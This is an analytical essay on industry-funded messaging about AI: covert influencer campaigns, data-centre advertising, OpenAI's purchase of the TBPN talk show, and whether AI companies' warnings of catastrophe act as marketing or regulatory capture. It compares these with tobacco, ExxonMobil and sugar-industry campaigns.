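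This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, and fairly strong evidence that it paid the influencers, but it does not establish who paid Urban Legend. Only one post disclosed that it was an ad and named a sponsor, Build American AI. For the rest, Dowdell had to infer the client from who would benefit. For example, some of the articles supported the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia would gain from these sales, but they were also Trump administration policy, so a political group could have paid for the articles. Other campaigns promoted the work of an adviser at Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with links to David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI. An influencer might promote such articles for a different client, or because a client liked the articles' arguments.

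The mixed targets also suggest that the campaigns had several clients. Many campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", and it would be odd for a group with Brockman's support to pay for attacks on his own company. Others attacked "AI doomers" or opposed regulation, while three of the promoted articles expressed a cautious view of AI. Most of the more than 8,000 posts that Dowdell found with the same kind of link had nothing to do with AI.

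Some of the articles were probably paid placements too. Trending Politics filed four of the five it contributed under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements formatted as articles, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales. Urban Legend created its first link to that piece within two and a half hours of publication. The timing suggests coordination, though a marketing firm that watches the site closely could also have reacted that quickly.

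A reader in this case may be unaware of two payments, one to the influencer and one for the article. The influencer appears to recommend the article out of conviction, and the article appears to be journalism. Even a reader who discovered the payment to the influencer would have no obvious way to find out who paid for the article, or whether the same client paid for both.

### Data-centre advertising

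Companies are more open when they advertise data centres. Meta ran its campaign about farming towns in Iowa and New Mexico under its own name, so viewers could tell who was speaking.

Viewers could not easily tell whom the ads were meant to reach. The New York Times reported that Meta spent $6.4 million on the campaign in the last two months of 2025 and ran it in eight state capitals and Washington. Local stations would have been enough to reach people living near data centres, so the choice of cities suggests that Meta also hoped to influence lawmakers. Meta did not have to report the ads to the FEC as election spending because they did not support or oppose a candidate.

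Meta's message was also selective. It emphasised jobs and the revival of small towns, but opponents of data centres mostly have other concerns. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. An ad about a farmer's son who can now work near home may be true, but it does not address a neighbour's concern about noise or water.

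Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November. Advertising had clearly not persuaded most of these voters by then, but we can't tell from the results alone whether opposition would have been stronger without it.

### OpenAI's talk show

A company can also buy a show that discusses it. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 2 that it had acquired TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network. Jordi Hays and John Coogan host the live talk show for three hours every weekday. Many people in the technology industry follow it, and its guests include founders and executives from across the industry.

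In a message to staff, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence and continue to run its own programming. She wrote that the purchase agreement explicitly protected this independence, which she called "foundational to their credibility". That is true, and it also gives OpenAI a commercial reason to preserve it, because a show that viewers regarded as an OpenAI advert would soon be worth much less to the company.

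Other parts of the same message make the promise harder to rely on. TBPN is part of OpenAI's strategy organisation and reports to Chris Lehane, the political chief whom anonymous sources later accused of sidelining unwelcome economic research. Simo also wanted the TBPN team to help with communications and marketing outside the show, so the people who decide whether to invite a critic of OpenAI may also work on its publicity.

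This arrangement could affect the programme even if Lehane never gave an order. Presenters who work with OpenAI's staff every day may come to share their view of a story, or hesitate to embarrass them. Hays said in the announcement that the team was "moving from commentary to real impact" on how people around the world understand the technology. That aim is closer to a communications department's than to a news programme's.

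Regular viewers can tell who owns TBPN because OpenAI announced the purchase, but someone who sees a two-minute clip on social media may not know. Viewers who do know cannot tell whether OpenAI is keeping its promise, because they cannot see which guests the show decided not to invite. OpenAI did not name an outside person the presenters could complain to, or explain what would happen if it broke the promise.

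Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of the show before and after the sale, though one would be fairly easy to do because the episodes are online. A researcher could count how often critics of OpenAI appeared in the six months on either side of April 2026, and how much time the presenters gave to the company's failures compared with those of its rivals. It would be useful to compare coverage of OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal with coverage of Anthropic's 11 months of contractor chats without bioweapon filters, since both became public after the sale and embarrassed the company responsible.

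## Are warnings of catastrophe also a way of selling AI?

Most industry-funded films, adverts and influencer posts about AI present it as useful, patriotic or harmless. Yet leaders of AI companies also warn that it could kill everyone, which firms don't usually say about their products. Critics suspect that these warnings are also good for business. Some think the warnings advertise the product's power, some that they distract from harm AI already does, and others that they help win rules that burden smaller rivals.

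These charges concern motive and profit, but people who make them often conclude that the danger is invented. A warning can be true, sincere and profitable at the same time, and evidence about one of these may be useless for judging another.

| Question | Useful evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the warning true? | Tests of AI systems, past incidents, arguments that outside experts have checked | The speaker's share price |
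| Is it sincere? | What the speaker said before having a stake, and what the speaker gives up | Whether the danger turns out to be real |
| Does it profit the speaker? | Sales, investment and the laws that follow | How worried the speaker seems |

### Does fear advertise the product?

The charge that these warnings are advertising has four premises. Company leaders say AI may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Listeners infer that anything so dangerous must already be very capable. Some of them then buy the product, invest in the company or apply for a job there. The fourth premise is that the leaders give the warning to get that result.

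In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but presents the technology as a threat instead of a benefit. If he is right, a company can get free publicity from its critics. His main targets were academics and journalists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 follow-up, in which Vinsel complained that researchers who publicly condemn technology's harms often go on to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of those hurting people now.

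The idea of criti-hype applies only if the company's account is inflated. Company leaders have been more accurate about the speed of technical progress than most outsiders, so critics who took their claims about AI's growing abilities seriously were mostly right to do so. The claims about catastrophe need separate evidence.

Warnings plausibly attract investors and recruits. In an October 2025 essay about his fears, quoted by 404 Media, Jack Clark of Anthropic called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark was arguing for openness and caution, but an investor could easily read the line as praise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking them to give that reason to the companies they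 turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice and standards will rise across the industry. His account also implies that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire, but only among people who already think AI could be dangerous.

Warning of catastrophe in an interview can also increase an AI company's legal exposure. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. An executive who has said this in public cannot easily tell a court that nobody foresaw the danger. Warnings in a stock market filing reveal little about what a company believes, because they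 partly protect the company from legal claims by investors.

The premise about motive is the weakest of the four because the warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, though the paper dealt with accidents involving fairly modest machines, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

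Some of the best-known warnings also come from people who aren't selling AI products. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 after a decade there so that he could speak freely about the danger. His departure makes it less likely that his warnings were meant to promote the industry's products. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university.

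This history is good evidence that AI companies did not invent the danger as a sales pitch, but they may still use it as one. An executive may have held a belief for ten years before noticing that it appealed to investors.

### Do warnings draw attention from present harms?

According to the distraction charge, talk of extinction takes up some of the limited time that legislators and journalists have, which weakens rules on discrimination, deepfakes and surveillance, and companies talk about extinction to achieve this.

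*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies do something new by stressing a future catastrophe that makes present problems look small and that only they seem able to prevent. Tobacco companies, by contrast, answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a disaster. Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models in March 2023, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, but none of them paused. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States.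 Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Musk's conduct does look bad, because he registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the call for a pause. But the letter asked every laboratory to stop, and someone who would sincerely welcome a general pause may still refuse to stop alone. Failing to pause unilaterally is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, although for the same reason an executive gave up very little by signing.

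The von der Leyen example is less convincing than it first appears. Kayser-Bril attributes the words she repeated to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They did sign the statement, but so did Hinton and Bengio, and it was organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The AI Act became law in 2024 with duties for AI used in hiring, policing and credit, and extra rules for the most powerful general models. Worry about catastrophe seems to have added rules to the Act without replacing the others. When the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, it gave European competitiveness as its reason, not extinction risk.

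To show that warnings of extinction distract lawmakers from present harms, a critic would need an example of lawmakers dropping or weakening a measure against a present harm because they were busy with extinction. Kayser-Bril does not give one. He doubts that executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in an experiment that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about present harms.

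A more careful version of the complaint is about the quality of the arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when machines would pass a tipping point. Few of the papers considered who owns the infrastructure an uncontrollable AI would need, or how much power large technology companies already have. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to study these conditions now, since any future AI would depend on them.

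The review by Bareis and colleagues is relevant to whether the warnings are true, and it should lower a reader's confidence in the academic literature it covers. But they searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents and tests of 2025 and 2026, and they excluded blogs, books and company reports, where they acknowledge much of the debate takes place. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to the best arguments available now.

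### Do warnings block smaller rivals?

The day after Clark's essay drew attention, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

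Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, makes a similar accusation against large AI companies in general. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that they call AI dangerous to stop the free distribution of open-source models that compete with theirs. Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them.

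Almost everyone in this argument has money at stake. Sacks comes from an industry that invests in start-ups, and Ng runs a fund that creates them. Fortune (2025) reports that Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company. The accusation that warnings of catastrophe are a way of selling AI can still be checked step by step.

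The strategy works only if warnings lead to safety rules, the rules cost small companies proportionally more, and the large company gains more from weaker competition than it pays to comply. The second condition is plausible because large firms can spread the cost of compliance more easily, but it depends on whom a law covers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's safety law, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up below that line gains an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google, can afford lawyers and safety tests at least as easily as Anthropic can, so a costly rule would do little to remove them.

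Ng's version, about open models, holds up better against this objection. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot later monitor how people use the model or take it back. A law that required every developer to be able to do these things would be a nuisance for Anthropic, but open developers of any size would be unable to comply. Such a law might benefit Anthropic and still be justified if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

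Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe companies using safety for nearly the opposite purpose, to avoid binding rules. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests look sufficient. When a legislator proposes legal requirements, companies reply that the science of testing is too young. Amodei wrote in 2024, about an earlier California bill called SB 1047, that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had described the science in similar terms the year before. More research then makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary system more credible.

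Both statements about testing could be true, since a test may be good enough to alert a company but too unreliable to decide a court case. Yew and Judge worry that officials who judge a safety method only by its stated purpose may overlook its effect on the law. They do not argue that the methods fail.

Sacks thinks talk of danger leads to too much regulation, while Yew and Judge think talk of safety leads to too little. A company could cause both problems by asking for rules that match what it already does, since these would cost it almost nothing to follow but still inconvenience others. The best evidence of what a company wants is the legal text it gives to legislators.

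In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It would not require organisations that evaluate models to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

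Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that people in Congress treat a circulated bill as a request, so the draft showed what Anthropic was willing to settle for.

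The leaked bill is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account and fits Yew and Judge's much better. A company that wanted to use fear to burden its rivals with regulation would probably have asked for licences and easy government vetoes, and would not have offered to override the state laws Sacks was complaining about. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly called for mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company's next draft should show whether it changed its position after the criticism or asks for more in public than in private.

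### What would a sincere company give up?

Economists and biologists use the idea of a costly signal to judge whether someone means what they say. An action is informative if a sincere person would take it and an insincere one would not find it worthwhile. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $2 billion in sales and brings $1 billion in goodwill. A company that cared only about money would not delay, so the delay suggests that the company values safety at more than $1 billion. But if the goodwill is worth $3 billion, a company that cared only about money would delay too, and nobody could learn anything about its beliefs from the delay.

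Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November 2026 to January is a useful case because there are estimates of both its cost and its effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor releases a better model in that time, Anthropic may lose customers.

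Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Shareholders may have valued a reputation for caution more than the lost time, or they may have taken the delay as a hint that the next model was impressive, as they would if the warnings worked as advertising. Rumours that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption had also circulated over the weekend, and its shares had been volatile since the listing. The share price can't be used as proof that the company made a sacrifice, but one morning's trading isn't enough to separate these explanations. It also doesn't show what Amodei expected the company to lose when he made the decision, which determines how much of a sacrifice he meant to make.

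The six-week delay appears to have little effect on safety. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because the company is delaying one stage of training while its researchers keep improving AI with existing models.

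Those two or three days measure what the world gains and are little guide to what Anthropic loses. Critics who cite the estimate as proof that Amodei is insincere confuse the two, since a company can make a real sacrifice that achieves almost nothing. Still, a company that chose its measures only for their effect on safety would probably not have chosen this one first.

Anthropic's other new measure looks more effective. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving AI. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026)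 found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the result is not an independent check. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop, had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to braking from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the lower speed to 85.

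Moving staff may be a better signal than either measure. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Such people are scarce, and a rival would use them to build products. The signal is still imperfect, because better-behaved models are also better products.

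The financial risk has sometimes been clearer for individuals. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later that it would not take them. It would be very hard to explain his warnings as a way of selling AI, though he could be sincere and still be wrong.

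### The case against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors while weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories to the statement.

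The signatories include people with opposing views of AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI faster. Both can sign because they agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its words, although they disagree completely about whether the words are true. The number of signatures is therefore evidence about Anthropic's reputation, not about the size of the risk. Several signatories also have commercial interests of their own, including Verdon, who runs a chip company, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

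Soares, posting as So8res (2026), makes the argument about sincerity in more detail in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he is not confident about whether it is acceptable to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation that forced the choice. He thinks Anthropic's leaders do not speak or act as if they accepted this duty.

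In his defence, Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says his company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), acknowledges that talking about risk has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

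Someone who believed this defence would keep building AI, but so would someone who only wanted the profits, so Anthropic's continued building does not show whether it is sincere. Sincere and insincere leaders should respond differently to a law that would slow every company at once, because such a law would mostly remove the worry about less careful competitors, at least within one country. A sincere leader should support it even if it hurt the business. The weak bill that Anthropic circulated in October therefore damages its credibility more than its training of large models does.

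### Who pays for the alarm?

Ng and others accuse the safety movement of promoting a sponsored narrative too, one funded by philanthropists instead of companies. Much of this funding is on record. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gave the Center for AI Safety about $5.2 million in 2022. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave the institute digital coins worth about $665 million in 2021.

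Some of the philanthropists' money pays for stories. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots* under its own name as part of a campaign against autonomous weapons. The short film shows swarms of tiny drones murdering students, and it was as openly one-sided as any entry for the Future Vision XPRIZE. Open Philanthropy has also supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms.

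The recipients reply that donors do not control what they produce. The Future of Life Institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional, and Tarbell says its funders have no say over its journalists' work. OpenAI made much the same promise about its talk show, TBPN. In all three cases, a funder can still influence the work without giving orders, because it can choose whom to fund, and reporters who hope for another grant may guess what would please it. Newsrooms that host Tarbell reporters, however, have their own editors, who do not answer to the donor.

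Ng objects more specifically to message testing. He describes a large study in which a British group tested ways to alarm people about AI. Warnings of extinction mostly failed, while warnings about warfare, environmental damage, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. He fears that campaigners will now use whichever message works, even if it isn't what worries them. The AI super PACs do something similar with their adverts about drug prices. Testing a message is not dishonest in itself, and Ng agrees that all four subjects deserve serious attention. But it is manipulative for a group that cares about extinction to campaign on water use because water polls better. Ng suggests checking whether a group's position stays consistent, a check that would work on companies as well as campaigners.

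Some philanthropists also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit research lab. Some warnings from safety groups therefore fit the definition of an industry-sponsored narrative as well as Google's films do. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action fit it more clearly, because the company itself gave the money.

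These donors' funding has brought their investments little good publicity. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, both signed the statement against Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, faced a more direct accusation in 2024, when critics said a safety-testing company he had co-founded would profit from SB 1047, a bill his centre was sponsoring. He gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of one dollar.

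## What did tobacco, oil and sugar companies do, and is AI comparable?

Critics of AI companies often accuse them of copying the tobacco industry. In *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (2025), Jones and Sunderland of Issue One, a political reform group, quote former Facebook executive Tim Kendall, who told Congress in 2020 that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook". Kendall was describing how Facebook made its product addictive, not how it handled research or public opinion. A comparison that loose would fit almost any large company. It is more useful to compare the details of the tobacco, oil and sugar campaigns, because historians can now check what those companies believed against what they told the public.

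### The tobacco companies' promise

On January 4, 1954, American tobacco companies ran an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers in 258 cities, reaching an estimated 43 million people. The press had been reporting experiments on mice that linked cigarettes to cancer. The text, which PBS Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces, calls the experiments inconclusive and says there is "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research under a nationally respected scientist. Fourteen companies and trade groups signed the statement, so readers could see who was behind it.

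The advertisement proves little on its own, because some scientists did still doubt the link in 1954, and an industry lawyer later recalled that many officials expected the claims about cancer to collapse. The case against the companies rests on papers from their own laboratories. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who visited leading researchers in the United States and Canada in 1958 reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1961 memo at Liggett and Myers described materials in tobacco as "cancer causing".

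Tobacco executives continued to publicly deny the link between smoking and disease. George Weissman of Philip Morris said in 1957 that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link. In 1990, RJ Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking, and encouraged the principal to tell the fifth grade. It was hardly possible to hold this doubt honestly in 1990, although someone could have in 1954.

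The promised research also served the companies' own interests, which the advertisement did not mention. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the chief executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose first scientific chairman testified in 1960 that it had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. Jones and Sunderland note that some industry money went to research that blamed pet birds for lung cancer.

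The committee could help the companies without falsifying results, because sound research on other causes of disease gave them something to announce and made it seem unsettled whether smoking caused disease. In 1970 Philip Morris's research director wrote that the industry was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease".

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes another document, a 1989 planning paper written for a large tobacco company based in Britain. It showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work but promoted them anyway, to avoid binding laws and gain credibility with governments. AI companies also make voluntary promises, but no comparable paper from an AI company has come to light. When a company abandons a safety pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to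 pause, outsiders cannot tell from the event alone whether the company ever meant to keep the pledge, though a similar planning paper could settle the question.

### Cigarettes on screen

Tobacco companies also paid to put cigarettes in places that did not look like advertising. In 1937 and 1938 American Tobacco gave film stars $218,750 to endorse Lucky Strike, but those endorsements ran in ordinary adverts. By the 1980s the companies were paying to have cigarettes appear in the films themselves, where viewers could not tell a paid placement from a director's choice. California Healthline's *Smoking Should Factor in Movie Ratings, Anti-Tobacco Advocates Say* reports on a study of 1,500 internal documents, made public through a legal settlement in 1998, which found that the companies had pursued placements aggressively and given actors free cigarettes. Philip Morris paid $350,000 to get its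 Lark brand into the James Bond film *Licence to Kill*.

E-cigarette makers later sought product placements too. In *Efforts to Secure Nicotine and Cannabis Product Placements in Popular Media*, Wakefield, Bialous and colleagues (2025) examined 451 documents released in litigation and found that Ploom, the forerunner of Juul, wanted placements so it could reach more people and look more credible.

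Smoking on screen probably does lead some teenagers to smoke, but researchers disagree about how many. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* recounts one of the first studies, in which young people who had seen the most smoking in films were 2.7 times as likely to start as those who had seen the least. The researchers attributed 52 percent of the new smoking in the group to films. Later estimates are lower. In *Impact of Smoking and Vaping in Films on Smoking and Vaping Uptake*, Hassanein, Barker and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 studies that followed more than 28,000 adolescents who had never smoked, and found that high exposure raised the risk of starting by 39 percent. If 10 in every 100 lightly exposed teenagers took up smoking, about 14 in every 100 heavily exposed ones would.

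Chapman and Farrelly (2011), in *Four Arguments against the Adult-Rating of Movies with Smoking Scenes*, object that smoking in films always appears alongside other content. Teenagers drawn to risk may choose films with a lot of violence, swearing and sex, and those films also contain more smoking. One study of 71 popular films found a correlation of 0.995 between exposure to smoking and exposure to other adult content. With a correlation that high, statistical adjustment cannot separate their effects.

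Hassanein and colleagues have a partial answer. Many of the studies controlled for thrill-seeking, and there is evidence that films had a larger effect on teenagers who were otherwise unlikely to smoke, which is hard to explain if rebellious teenagers were simply picking rougher films. But this doesn't separate the effect of smoking on screen from the effect of the films' other content.

Even a reliable estimate of the effect of smoking in films would not measure the effect of the industry's payments, because directors also have their own reasons to show smoking, as they do to show murderous robots. Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues (2016), in *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies*, found smoking in 79 percent of the top American films of 1999, the year after the settlement restricted paid placement. The tobacco findings also concern an act that teenagers can copy,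 so they are weak evidence of whether a film like *Sweetwater* changes anyone's opinion of AI.

### What Exxon and Mobil told newspaper readers

In an internal briefing in 1982, Exxon estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the world by 1.3 to 3.1 degrees Celsius. It also said that nobody had yet found unambiguous evidence of warming and that scientists were unlikely to detect any before 1995. In 1997 Mobil, which merged with Exxon two years later, paid for a column on the opinion page of The New York Times shortly before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate a plan of action on climate change. The column began, "Let's face it: The science of climate change is too uncertain", and argued against a plan that could damage economies.

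In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) tried to avoid cherry-picking quotations by coding every relevant document they could obtain, including those ExxonMobil had offered in its defence. They sorted 187 documents by how easily the public could see them, then recorded whether each acknowledged or doubted that warming was real and human-caused. They each independently coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on about nine in ten.

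| Type of document | Collected | Took a position | Share of those that acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Reports, speeches and other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials in The New York Times | 36 | 26 | 12% |

An advertorial is a paid advertisement in the style of an editorial. Of the advertorials that took a position, 81 percent expressed only doubt.

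These percentages depend on which doubts Supran and Oreskes counted as reasonable. They did not count it against the company if a document from 1990 or earlier questioned whether the world was warming, or if one from 1995 or earlier questioned whether humans were responsible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body, first reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995. Almost all the internal documents date from before 1990, so the rule affects them most. Without it, 61 percent of them both acknowledge and doubt human-caused warming, and only 17 percent acknowledge it without expressing doubt.

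Exxon's scientists wrote that warming was likely and that much about it was uncertain, as most climate scientists did at the time. The popular account, in which the company was privately certain and publicly sceptical, is therefore too simple. The advertorials gave readers only the uncertainty. Supran and Oreskes accept ExxonMobil's point that it did not suppress its research, much of which it published in scientific journals. But far more people read The New York Times, where the advertorials ran, than read those journals.

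*Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers ExxonMobil's two main objections. One, from company vice president Vijay Swarup, was that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3 percent of the available advertorials. They replied that most of the others had nothing to do with climate. In a longer addendum, they searched 1,448 advertisements and found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on climate change. Of these, 72 percent expressed doubt, down from 81 percent in their earlier analysis, but the advertisements still contrasted with the company's scientific papers.

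Swarup also objected that the study conflated two separate companies. This partly weakens the most quotable comparison, since Exxon wrote the 1982 briefing and Mobil placed the 1997 advertorial. But Mobil had also warned its own managers, in a 1983 status report, that burning fossil fuels could raise the world's temperature and that public concern might lead to restrictions on fuel. In 1995 it helped write an industry coalition's primer, which rejected the arguments of climate contrarians. Two years later it used the advertorial to tell newspaper readers that scientists still did not know what role man-made gases might play. In 2000 the merged company ran an advertorial titled "Unsettled Science".

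Both sides of this dispute had sponsors. Swarup cited a critical review of the study without mentioning that ExxonMobil had paid for the review. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has also supported journalism critical of Exxon, helped pay for the original study, which Supran and Oreskes disclosed. Because of that disclosure, readers can allow for the fund's interest more easily than for ExxonMobil's, and they can check the coding in either case.

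In 2023 Supran and Oreskes, with the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, published a further study in *Science*. They compared the warming projections that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the test, which was as good as the projections of independent scientists. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of about 0.2 degrees per decade. ExxonMobil answered that people who say "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions.

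A company misleads the public if it contradicts what it believes, even if the belief later turns out to be wrong, so the accuracy of the forecasts matters less to the charge of deception than it may seem. By showing that the forecasts were accurate, the 2023 study gives a measure of what newspaper readers lost by not hearing about them.

### The sugar industry's review

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, commissioned three Harvard nutritionists to review the research on diet and heart disease. It paid them $6,500, roughly $50,000 in 2016 dollars. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, played down the evidence against sugar, pointed to fat as a cause of heart disease and did not mention the foundation. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published the correspondence behind it in 2016. According to Scientific American's *Sugar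 Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the foundation looked at drafts and made clear that it wanted to protect sugar's reputation. A foundation executive told the scientists that a draft was "quite what we had in mind".

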